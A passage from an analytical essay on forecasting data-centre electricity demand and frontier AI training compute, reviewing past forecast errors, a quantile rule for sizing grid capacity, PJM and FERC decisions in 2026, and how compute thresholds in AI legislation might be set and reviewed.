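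Six hits out of six would favour 90% coverage over 70% coverage by about 4.5 to 1, while five out of six would be almost no evidence either way. Ruling out 70% coverage at the usual 5% level would take nine hits in a row, and showing that coverage is at least 90% would take 29.

Real backtests contain even less information than this, because their forecasts overlap. Three-year forecasts made in 2020 and 2021 share two years of shocks. Six three-year forecasts made a year apart cover eight years, which is too short for even three forecasts that don't overlap.

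Pooling many series helps, as when Farmer and Lafond tested one formula on 53 technologies. But the series must not all depend on the same events. For instance, ERCOT compared the load requested with the load drawn at many sites, but all of them were due to open within three years of the same boom.

### Electricity forecasts that were too high

Past forecasts of computers' electricity use include several large errors. In *Forbes* in 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills claimed that the internet used 8% of US electricity and all computers 13%, and that computers would use half within 10 to 20 years. The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey has been correcting such claims since then. In *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (2026), a talk to Ohio manufacturers, he says the internet actually used 1% at the time and all computers 3%.

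Most of that error came from the starting value. Growth from 13% to 50% is a factor of 3.8, which would have raised a starting value of 3% to only 12%. *New report out today* (Koomey, 2026) reports that all computing used about 6% of the world's electricity in 2024.

Another popular claim of the period was that internet traffic doubled every 100 days, or grew 12.6x a year. Koomey found that it was doubling only once a year. Extrapolating the faster rate for three years would have overestimated traffic about 250-fold.

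The next alarm was based on a real trend. According to the National Academies' *Context on Data Center Energy Use and Impacts* (2025), US data centres doubled their electricity use between 2000 and 2005, and Congress asked for a study because it was concerned that they could use a third of the country's energy by 2030. The Environmental Protection Agency's 2007 report to Congress estimated that data centres used 61 TWh in 2006, or 1.5% of US electricity. It projected that their consumption would nearly double again by 2011, to more than 100 TWh, if efficiency improved only at its current pace.

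The concern about 2030 was simple extrapolation. Doubling every five years from 1.5% leads to 42% of 2006 consumption by 2030, or about a third if total consumption also grows 1% a year. (The arithmetic fits a third of electricity, not of all energy.)

The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimates that US data centres still used only about 60 TWh in 2014. It is the second most recent in a series of studies by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Computing services expanded greatly in the 2010s, but electricity use stayed nearly level. Early data centres had been wasteful, with standard equipment, poorly designed cooling, and servers that drew nearly full power while idle. Operators fixed much of this, and companies moved work from their own server rooms to large, efficient cloud facilities. The 2008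 recession also slowed growth.

Utilities overestimated demand in the same period. *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (Koomey, Schmidt and Das, 2025), a report for the Bipartisan Policy Center, compares the forecasts of 14 utilities and grid operators with what they later generated. Together they supply about three-quarters of US electricity. Between 2009 and 2023, their forecasts were typically too high. A rolling backtest would have revealed that bias after a few years.

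### A flat forecast before a rise

Berkeley Lab made the opposite mistake in its 2016 report, where its forecasts were too low. It estimated 70 TWh for 2014 and expected use to stay constant until 2020 if current trends continued. In its other scenarios, greater efficiency reduced consumption. Shehabi and colleagues later found that actual use from 2018 to 2020 was above every scenario, mainly because Berkeley Lab had not anticipated the rise of AI. In 2017, servers with AI chips became numerous enough to affect the national total.

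A planner who assumed data centre demand would stay flat at 70 TWh would have made only a modest error at first. Data centres used 76 TWh in 2018 and about 2% of US electricity, or roughly 80 TWh, in 2020. But the estimate for 2023 was 176 TWh, two and a half times the planner's forecast.

The flat forecast started about 10 TWh too high, which hid the first years of growth and made the error appear later. Shehabi and colleagues revised the 2014 figure from 70 TWh down to about 60, partly because the earlier study had assumed that the power draw of the largest servers would grow by a fixed percentage a year, to levels that no manufacturer's servers ever reached.

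Shehabi and colleagues projected that data centers would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028, or 6.7% to 12% of US electricity. They got the ends of this range by setting the uncertain inputs to their highest or lowest values at once. The range therefore has no stated probability, and a coverage score would mean little.

The latest estimate of actual use in 2024 is 192 TWh, at the low end of the earlier projection for that year (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Berkeley Lab, June 2026 update). Berkeley Lab also lowered the figures for previous years because companies had received fewer AI chips than the sales data first suggested and servers that answer users' requests seemed less busy than it had assumed.

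Electricity use grew 14% from 2023 to 2024. At that rate, it would reach 324 TWh in 2028, almost exactly the bottom of the 2024 report's range. But Smith and colleagues expect faster growth. In their reference case, use grows 22% in 2025, for which the data are still partly projections, and 29% in 2026. It reaches 464 TWh in 2028, near the middle of that range, and 649 TWh in 2030.

Berkeley Lab models even the "actual" figures, using equipment sales and assumptions about how much power each machine draws. An error in those assumptions would affect both the forecast and the figures used to score it, so the forecast could look more accurate than it is.

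### The 3.4-month doubling

Forecasts of training compute have a shorter history but larger errors. OpenAI's 2018 analysis, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, found that the compute used in the largest training runs among well-known AI systems had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5x a year. The total increase from AlexNet, an image classifier, to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, was 300,000-fold.

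OpenAI didn't predict how long the trend would last, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that it would stop in the short term. The largest runs used hardware costing a few million dollars, and the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. Starting from $5 million, growth of 11.5x a year would reach $1 trillion in five years if prices stayed the same, so absolute limits were closer than they seemed.

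Others soon doubted that the trend could continue. According to Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends*, Carey (2018) pointed out in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that compute could not outgrow improvements in chips by so much for many years. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, calculated when the trend would become impossible. At Google's cloud prices, a training run on the trend line would cost more than $450 million at the end of 2021 and more than US GDP by June 2026. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would still exceed GDP by May 2027.

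Lohn and Musser also checked the trend against the supply of chips and found that, by the end of 2025, a single model on the trend line would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. Their chip count was rough, but a tenfold error would move the date by only a year, because the trend rose more than tenfold each year. A rough check against available resources can therefore be enough to reject a very steep trend.

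By then the slowdown had already started. GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days to train, while the trend line predicted 20,000 for the largest model at that date. (One petaFLOPS-day is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.) Lohn and Musser put the trend at just over a million petaFLOPS-days by the end of 2021. Extended at the same rate to December 2026, it gives

9 × 10^25 × 2^(59 / 3.4) ≈ 1.5 × 10^31 FLOP

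That is about 16,000 times Epoch's estimate for GPT-6 Astra, the current record. A 100-day run of this size would need about 5 billion H100s at 35% utilisation, roughly 300 times the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. The chips would draw 7,000 GW at 1.4 kW each.

Lohn and Musser correctly predicted that the trend would break, but a limit on growth does not determine its rate. They concluded that future progress would depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute. They also estimated that a model 100 times as large as GPT-3 would need at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days, or about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Little more than a year later, OpenAI released GPT-4, trained with about half that much compute. From GPT-3 to Astra, the largest runs grew by an average of 3.6x a year, much less than the earlier trend's 11.5x but still enough to pass successive legal thresholds.

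Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, measured slower growth than OpenAI had, using 123 systems instead of 15. Across all systems from 2012 to early 2022, compute doubled every 5.7 months. They also analyzed a group of especially large models separately, beginning with AlphaGo in late 2015, and found that their compute doubled about every ten months. They compared both results with a 2021 analysis by Alex Lyzhov, which found a doubling time of more than two years between 2018 and 2020.

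Enough time has passed to test all these growth rates against the current record of about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP. The table's row for Lyzhov starts from GPT-3 and uses a two-year doubling time. The rows for Sevilla and colleagues start from 8 × 10^23 FLOP, the early-2022 endpoint of their trend for large models.

| Growth rate | Doubling time | Largest run implied for December 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
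| OpenAI, 2012 to 2018 | 3.4 months | 1.5 × 10^31 FLOP | 16,000 times too high |
| Lyzhov, 2018 to 2020 | 24 months | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | 300 times too low |
| Sevilla and colleagues, large models | 9.9 months | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 20 times too low |
| Sevilla and colleagues, all models since 2012 | 5.7 months | 9 × 10^26 FLOP | almost none |

The match in the last row is partly luck, since outsiders know Astra's compute only to within a factor of three or more. Uncertainty of that size cannot explain the much larger errors in the other rows. The trend for large models came from 16 systems, and Sevilla and colleagues warned that its slower growth might be noise. A forecaster who preferred that trend because it described the frontier most directly would have expected the first crossing of 10^26 FLOP in late 2027, but it happened in February 2025.

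### Shared causes of the errors

Most of the failed forecasts used a short span of data next to a turning point. OpenAI's series ended just after AlphaGo Zero, which used an exceptional amount of compute for its time, so growth looked very fast. Lyzhov's comparison started from AlphaGo Zero, and growth looked very slow because the most compute-intensive model of 2020 used only 1.5 times as much.

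Data center electricity use doubled from 2000 to 2005, then stayed nearly flat until the rise of AI. Extending the doubling from 2006 gives 185 TWh for 2014, about three times the actual figure, while extending the plateau from 2014 gives 60 TWh for 2023, about a third of the actual figure. These errors nearly cancel, leaving a bias of less than 3%, so a forecaster should report the average size of the errors, ignoring their sign, as well as the bias.

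Assumptions about efficiency also caused errors in both directions. The 2007 projection was too high because it assumed that efficiency would keep improving at its existing pace, just before operators found large savings. The 2016 report correctly projected further savings, but its forecast was too low because it assumed that data centres would keep doing the same kinds of computing. After data centres took on AI work, efficiency kept improving but total energy use rose.

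A check against the available money, chips or power would have revealed the flaws in extrapolating the 3.4-month trend and in predicting that computers would use half of all electricity. It would not have helped with the 2016 report, because its forecast of flat demand was physically possible. That forecast needed frequent updates. Sales of AI servers were already rising in 2017, but Berkeley Lab's next full report did not come out until December 2024.

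A backtest can show how a method handles a turning point only if the test period includes one. Between 2010 and 2016, a flat line would have passed every one-year test of US data-centre electricity use and scored better than any growth curve. When a series has no turning point, the forecaster can add older or related series that have one, and report the worst error alongside the average.

### Koomey's case against the present forecasts

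Koomey argues that the current forecasts repeat the pattern of 1999 and 2007. Utilities earn money from additional sales and investment, and an outage is worse for them than spare capacity that customers pay for. Technology companies want to be sure of power if they decide to build. Both therefore have a reason to exaggerate demand, and developers inflate the figures further by filing duplicate applications. Koomey quotes the head of the power company Vistra as saying that the queues may overstate what gets built by three to five times.

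Electricity use is the number of computations divided by the computations per kilowatt-hour, and Koomey and colleagues consider both very hard to predict. They say companies in a boom buy whatever equipment they can get and turn to efficiency later, as they did after 2005. They cite one example in which better software and hardware could improve matrix multiplication, a standard calculation, by a factor of 60,000. Koomey also notes that companies sell AI services for much less than they cost to provide, so demand may fall when prices rise. He expects the usual forecasts to be at the high end and wants planners to include scenarios in which AI's electricity use declines.

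Nvidia, which sells most of these chips, paid for the 2025 report, and Koomey has received funding from several other technology companies. Koomey also co-wrote Berkeley Lab's 2016 and 2024 reports, so the disagreement is partly among people who built the same model.

Smith and colleagues, however, conclude from the growth in the number and power of AI servers that demand for AI has so far outrun every gain in efficiency. Arman Shehabi, who led the 2024 report, told a National Academies workshop that more computing from the same power "just allows us to compute more". Koomey and colleagues agree that AI developers have so far put all their efficiency gains into larger and better models, but doubt that this will continue once customers have to pay the full cost.

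Epoch estimates that the world's AI computing capacity tripled in 2025, while computing per watt at the largest sites has improved about 1.4x a year. If all AI chips improved at that rate, their power demand would have grown 2.1x. For demand to stay flat, either capacity growth would have to fall to 1.4x a year or computing per watt would have to triple every year.

Some of the savings that produced the plateau are also no longer available. In 2014, 40% of data centres' electricity went to cooling and other overheads. AI facilities now have an average PUE of about 1.145, according to Smith and colleagues, so eliminating their overheads would save less than 13% of their electricity. Companies' own server rooms used over 60% of server electricity in 2014 but only about 10% by 2023, so moving their remaining work to the cloud would save little.

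More electricity could be saved in the AI servers themselves. Smith and colleagues assume that servers answering users' requests will average 20% utilisation in 2030 and draw 20% of their rated power when idle. If they draw 70% when working (an illustrative figure), idle servers account for more than half of these servers' electricity use. Companies could avoid much of that by sharing servers or switching off spare ones. This supports Koomey's view that efficiency could still surprise forecasters.

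The electricity data do not yet settle the dispute. Koomey points out that total US consumption did not grow between 2018 and 2023, and rose by only 2.1% in 2024 and 2.4% in 2025. But data centres' consumption rose by about 100 TWh between 2018 and 2023, so other uses must have fallen by a similar amount. The national total is a poor test of a forecast for one sector that uses less than 5% of it. It is also a poor guide to local limits, because growth is concentrated in parts of a few states, including Virginia, Texas and Georgia.

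Koomey's scepticism is more persuasive for 2030 than for 2027. Chip orders are a reasonable guide to the next six months to two years, but analysts' forecasts become much less certain after that. Smith and colleagues found that recent forecasts of AI chip shipments in 2030 were up to 50% lower than earlier ones, although expected revenue had risen because each chip is more powerful and more expensive. In early 2025, the International Energy Agency used a broadly similar method and projected that US data centres would use about 430 TWh in 2030, a third less than Berkeley Lab's 649 TWh.

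The estimate for 2026 will be a useful test. If growth had stayed at the 14% measured in 2024, data centres would use about 250 TWh this year, while the reference case implies about 300 TWh. Metered data from utilities would best show which figure is closer, because they do not depend on Berkeley Lab's assumptions about how heavily servers are used.

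## Deciding how much margin to leave and when to act

A planner with a well-tested forecast still has to turn a range of outcomes into one decision, such as how many gigawatts to build for. The median is rarely the best choice, because running short is usually worse than having some spare capacity.

### The quantile rule

Suppose each gigawatt of shortage costs Cu and each gigawatt of excess costs Co. A planner who has provided for a load of Q is considering one more gigawatt. If load turns out higher than Q, the extra gigawatt prevents a shortage and saves Cu. If load turns out lower, it stands idle and costs Co. With F as the probability that load stays at or below Q, the extra gigawatt is worth building as long as (1 − F) × Cu is greater than F × Co. The two are equal when

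F = Cu / (Cu + Co)

so the planner should build for that quantile of the forecast.

If a forecast has a median of 30 GW and a standard deviation of 0.35 in natural logarithms, and each gigawatt of shortage costs three times as much as each gigawatt of excess, the right quantile is 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%. That quantile is 0.674 standard deviations above the median, so the planning level is 30 × e^(0.674 × 0.35), or about 38 GW. Planning for 38 GW instead of 30 GW lowers the expected cost of errors by about 19%.

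| Cost of shortage relative to excess | Quantile | Planning level |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 25% | 24 GW |
| Equal | 50% | 30 GW |
| 3 times | 75% | 38 GW |
| 10 times | 91% | 48 GW |

The level also depends on the width of the forecast. With a standard deviation of 0.5 and the same median, the 75th percentile is 42 GW. A forecast that is too narrow therefore leads to too little capacity even if the median is right. A backtest can check for this by measuring the pinball loss at the chosen quantile, which is proportional to the planner's cost.

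The cost of excess capacity can often be estimated from a price. The grid operator PJM is prepared to pay up to $555 per megawatt-day on average for new capacity in a special procurement, so an unneeded gigawatt could cost $203 million a year. The cost of a shortage depends on how many hours of power cuts one more gigawatt would prevent. If, for illustration, it would prevent 60 hours a year and each lost megawatt-hour costs customers $10,000, the shortage costs $600 million a year, about three times as much as the excess. At 20 hours, the two costs are about equal and the median forecast is the right choice.

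The rule assumes that each gigawatt of shortage costs the same, but the second usually costs more than the first because outages get longer and deeper, which justifies a higher planning level. In a growing region, demand may also catch up with excess capacity within a year or two, in which case the planner pays only for building early. The usual reserve for breakdowns and hot weather comes on top of the planning level, so a planner who also widens the load forecast to cover those risks counts them twice.

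### Who bears the costs

Planners who agree on the forecast can still choose different capacities because they bear different costs. In the example, 38 GW is best for someone who bears the costs of both unused capacity and shortages. Suppose a utility can recover four-fifths of the cost of unused capacity from its customers, while regulators hold it fully responsible for shortages. Its cost ratio is 15 to 1, so under the same rule it would plan for 51 GW. Households that pay for any excess, and for whom a shortage would mainly mean that some data centres open late, might put the ratio at 1 to 1 and prefer 30 GW.

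AI companies have the most to lose from delay and would pay only part of the cost of an excess, so they also tend to favour a high planning level. Much of the American dispute over data centres is therefore about who pays. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026) urges PJM to make large new users pay for the generation and infrastructure that serve them. If those users paid, the companies asking for a high planning level would also bear the cost of setting it too high.

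### Lead time

A planner also has to decide when to start. Waiting for the next review brings better information, but the response will be ready later. It is worth starting now if

chance of crossing before a delayed response would be ready > cost of starting now / loss avoided by starting now

A delayed response begins at the next review, so the period to consider is the time until that review plus the lead time.

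The region with a peak of 75 GW and growth of 6% a year reaches its fixed limit of 90 GW in about three years. With a yearly volatility of 4%, the first-crossing formula gives a 16% chance that the peak crosses the limit within two years, 53% within three and 92% within five. The table assumes annual reviews, and its lead times and cost ratios are illustrative.

| Response | Lead time | Chance of crossing within the lead time plus a year | Cost / loss avoided | Start now? |
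|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented gas turbines | 1 year | 16% | 40% | no |
| Agreements to cut load in an emergency | 1 year | 16% | 5% | yes |
| Power station | 4 years | 92% | 50% | yes |
| Transmission line | 7 years | over 99% | 60% | yes |

The power station will probably be ready a year after the crossing and the line four years after it, so the region needs the quick responses to cover the gap. If the peak grows as expected for another year, the figure for the turbines will rise to 54%, and it will be time to rent them.

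Real lead times are just as uneven. A developer can build a gigawatt data centre in about two years. PJM's new fast track for power plants of at least 250 MW accepts up to ten requests a year, only from projects that can come online within three years, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for ‘shovel-ready’ power projects*. Other plants take longer. The developer of a 1,300 MW gas plant in Ohio was aiming for 2030 and wanted to change equipment because of a shortage, but the federal regulator FERC refused the necessary waiver, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Denies Gas Plant Developer’s Waiver Request to Change Equipment* (2026). Google agreed in October to buy 890 MW of new output from upgrades to Constellation's existing nuclear stations, due in stages between about 2028 and the end of 2032, according to the investor newsletter Gayed (2026), in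 *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage*. AEP Ohio expects new transmission lines to take seven to ten years.

Legislatures can amend laws faster than utilities can build transmission lines, but training compute also grows faster than electricity load. New York's RAISE Act takes effect about a year after the governor first signed it, and drafting took additional time. If the largest training run grows 4x a year, a threshold set just above today's largest run could be far below the largest one by the time it applies. In the earlier example of a tenfold gap, the chance of a crossing was 8% within one year and 77% within two. A legislature that reviews its law annually and needs a year to amend it could take two years to respond, so it should use the 77%.

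### Responses that keep their value if the forecast is wrong

Some responses cost little if the load never arrives. One is staged construction, in which a utility obtains land and permits for the full planning level but builds only part of it at first. In the 30 GW example, suppose the utility builds for 30 GW and spends a tenth of the cost of the other 8 GW on preparing for it. Let one unit be the cost of an excess gigawatt. If load stays below 30 GW, the utility has wasted 0.8 units instead of 8. If load is higher, the second stage may be late. The two cases are equally likely, so staging is cheaper on average if the delay costs less than 7.2 units, the cost of a 2.4 GW shortage.

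Minimum-payment contracts, such as AEP Ohio's, move the cost of an idle line from other customers to the developer, though the line itself is still wasted. They also screen out speculative requests, which narrows the range of the forecast.

A curtailable connection lets the grid operator reduce a customer's supply when power is short. This lowers the cost of a shortage, because a site that has agreed to the cuts and prepared for them loses less. If a shortage in the example then costs only as much as an excess, the planning level falls from 38 GW to 30 GW.

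Backstop procurement is the purchase of extra capacity after the regular market has failed to provide enough. An operator that waits until it has measured a shortage has little time left to fill it. PJM's existing rules allowed a backstop only after three auctions in a row had fallen short, according to PJM's *Problem/Opportunity Statement* (2026). With annual auctions, that means waiting about two years after the first shortfall. PJM's board decided in January 2026 to act sooner.

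### What PJM and FERC decided in 2026

RTO Insider reports that PJM's independent market monitor asked FERC, in a complaint, for a stricter rule under which large loads could not connect until there was enough capacity and transmission to serve them. FERC denied the complaint. It found that the monitor had not proved PJM's existing rules unreasonable, according to a summary by the New York State Reliability Council (NYSRC, 2026). The rule would have prevented a shortage by making data centres wait, so they would have borne most of the burden of slow construction.

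On 18 June 2026 FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify or revise their rules for single-site customers of 50 MW or more that connect to high-voltage lines. White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules* sets out the main demands. Operators should:

- require a minimum payment towards the grid, backed by credit, so that other customers don't pay for data centres that fail to appear;
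- require applicants to disclose similar requests they have made elsewhere, which would help forecasters remove duplicates;
- finish studies of new loads within 60 to 90 days;
- offer interim, non-firm service while upgrades are under way.

Consumer advocates from five states replied that the PJM order did not address who pays for network upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). White & Case notes that FERC leaves states with the main tools for protecting households, and that the evidence behind the orders may not survive a legal challenge. In its November response, PJM proposed to study new loads and new generation together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). This could show whether each new load has enough supply, but a year is a long time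 when a large data centre takes two years to build.

On 9 October, FERC rejected most of PJM's August plan to cut power to new data centres first in a shortage unless they brought their own capacity. FERC objected that the rule would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed" (quoted in Gayed), which is a matter for the states. The plan also appeared discriminatory, according to Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026). FERC accepted only the definition of a large load and a registry of such loads.

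PJM may submit a new version of its plan. For now, capacity auctions will still count the demand that the plan would have excluded, so forecasters don't need to add it back. PJM also has to plan for a higher quantile of demand than if it could rely on new data centres to cut their use first. The non-firm services in FERC's June orders could provide some of those cuts, but only from customers who choose these services.

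The backstop has progressed further. In April, PJM proposed to buy nearly 15 GW of capacity that could come online by June 2031, according to *PJM’s Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026) by the property firm CBRE. CBRE thought the purchase was unlikely to lower prices for ratepayers. In May, PJM moved the purchase forward from 2027 to September 2026. Its board chair called waiting a "heightened reliability risk", according to Acharya's *PJM moves up ‘backstop’ reliability auction to September* (2026). In July, the board set the initial target at 6,831 MW, the shortfall in that month's capacity auction.

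On 29 September, the day before bidding was due to open, FERC accepted the plan but suspended it for five months. It wanted further work on who pays, companies that leave PJM, and the collateral that electricity suppliers must post, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice*. PJM filed an amended version a month later. Under the terms described in PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026), bidding would run from 1 to 28 March 2027 for contracts of up to 15 years. PJM would first recalculate the shortfall, then subtract any capacity that large customers had already contracted for themselves.

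The recalculation could matter more than any other change. Jefferies analysts cited in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) say the amount needed could be as little as 630 MW after utilities lowered their forecasts of large loads. That is 91% below the July shortfall. PJM's total requirement was about 156 GW, so cutting it by 4% would be enough to produce this drop. Because a shortage is a small difference between two large numbers, modest forecast errors can create or remove most of it.

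At the price cap, 6,831 MW would cost $1.4 billion a year and 630 MW only $130 million. If 630 MW is enough, the five-month delay may keep customers from committing more than $1 billion a year to capacity they don't yet need. But the lower forecasts could be wrong too, and growing demand would probably use the extra capacity eventually. PJM could buy the smaller amount in March and plan a second purchase that goes ahead only if signed contracts and meter readings pass a stated level.

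### Changing compute thresholds

For a compute threshold, a shortage means that a dangerous model falls outside the rules, and an excess means that a harmless model falls under them. Legislators can estimate the cost of an excess from the work of compliance and enforcement. The harm from a shortage is much harder to estimate, and people who disagree about it will want different thresholds even if they accept the same forecast of training compute.

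A scheduled review limits how outdated a threshold can become. California's law requires one every year. If the largest training run grows 4x a year, and the number of models above a given compute level triples each time that level falls tenfold, the number of new models above a fixed threshold nearly doubles between reviews. A frontier-connected threshold, which is set relative to the largest run, adjusts automatically but can exempt models that are more capable than last year's best. Regulators could also keep a fixed threshold and add other criteria, such as the developer's size or the model's measured abilities.

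In June 2026 Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a threshold of this kind for a US federal law. The rules would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the level in California and New York, but only if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. These developers would have to publish risk reports and hire independent evaluators, and the government could block dangerous deployments.

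*Beyond FLOPs* (2026) points out that distillation and better training methods let developers build very capable models with less compute, which is the argument for the lower number. Anthropic released models in 2026 that advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP.

The case against the proposal is that a fixed threshold eventually captures too many models. Kumar and Manning expect 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, compared with 45 to 148 above 10^26. The size criteria would reduce the first figure, but perhaps not by much. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which are all large enough to qualify, trained 19 of the 33 models on Epoch AI's 2025 list. If their share stays the same, the proposal would cover about 60 to 175 of the models in the forecast, and more if other large developers are counted. That is at least as many as a 10^26 threshold would cover with no size criteria.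 Small companies would benefit most because they would be exempt, but a regulator would still have many models to review.

Exempting small companies is also risky, because a small developer could distil a dangerous model from a larger one. A capability test would detect such a model, but the developer can run it only after at least some of the training, while it knows the planned compute beforehand. A law could use compute to decide who has to test, then base any further duties on the results.

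Regulators can apply the quantile rule to staffing. If the distribution is log-normal, Kumar and Manning's range for 10^25 FLOP has a median of about 178 models and a 75th percentile of about 222. A regulator that considers a missed review three times as bad as an idle reviewer should prepare to review 222 models. As with staged construction, it could hire permanent staff for the median and keep outside evaluators on call for the rest.

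### When a limit changes what it measures

Companies may change their behaviour to avoid limits, and a forecast based on data from before a rule took effect may miss the change. The US export rule withdrawn in May 2025 would have let buyers in many countries import the equivalent of 1,700 H100 chips without a licence. Anthropic's *Securing America's Compute Advantage* warned that smugglers could make repeated purchases just below that number. A developer could also split a 90 MW data centre into two 45 MW sites to avoid rules that begin at 50 MW, or replace some training with distillation if the parent model's compute doesn't count towards a legal threshold.

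A forecaster can check whether developers are keeping models under a legal threshold by looking for a cluster just below it. Suppose the forecaster would expect 11 models just below the threshold and 10 just above, based on the distribution of model sizes farther away on both sides. If the actual counts are 17 and 4, developers have probably kept about six models under the threshold. With counts this small, errors in estimating compute could produce the same pattern, so models with reported compute are the best evidence.

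Rules about who pays can affect forecasts. Under PJM's amended backstop plan, utilities report their expected firm growth in large loads, and each zone's share of the cost depends on its contribution to that growth. This gives utilities a reason to report low figures, whereas they previously had reasons to report high ones. The change may have contributed to the recent forecast cuts, although cancelled and delayed projects could also explain them.

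A good forecast can also look wrong because people acted on it. If PJM forecasts a shortage in 2028 and buys enough capacity to prevent it, the forecast was still useful. The forecaster should state what policy the forecast assumes so that others can score it later, and ideally give a second forecast that includes the expected response.

### A template for reporting a forecast

The template below uses the earlier two-phase forecast of the largest training run. The decision, the trigger and the error interval are illustrative.

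| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | first release of a model trained with more than 10^28 FLOP |
| What counts | all training of the model, including reinforcement learning |
| Data | Epoch AI's estimates, with a copy saved in December 2026 |
| Present value | 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, to within a factor of 3 |
| Curves and weights | 5x a year (15%); 4x, then 2.5x from 2028 (45%); 2.5x (25%); 1.7x (15%) |
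| Crossing date | median July 2028; 60% by the end of 2028; 85% by the end of April 2029 |
| Left out | yearly shocks and the error in the present value, which could move the median by a year or more |
| Policy assumed | no new legal limit on training or chip exports |
| Decision | whether to start drafting stricter duties for models above 10^28 FLOP |
| Lead time | two years, with annual reviews |
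| Trigger | start if the chance of crossing within three years is above 25% |
| Result | the chance is at least 85%, so start now |
| Past accuracy | bias, interval coverage and worst error of earlier forecasts |
| Next update | June 2027, or earlier if a signal appears |

The forecaster should choose in advance which signals to watch and say how each would change the forecast. For this forecast, a training run on 400,000 of the latest chips would make the faster curves more likely. If no site has the equivalent of 3 million H100s by mid-2028, the slower curves become more likely. If a disclosure changes the estimate for the record model by more than a factor of two, the forecast would need a new starting value. A change in the counting rules would require a new series.

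The most useful signals of grid load are signed contracts, construction starts, withdrawals and meter readings. Howland (2026), in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*, reports that the Department of Energy has asked for a way to track continuously whether each project enters service or is "delayed, reduced, or cancelled". PJM's new registry could provide much of that information.

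Not every signal requires a new decision. If a revised forecast moves a crossing from 3.1 years away to 2.9, a utility that has already started a seven-year transmission project doesn't need to change that project, but it may need to sign its curtailment agreements sooner.
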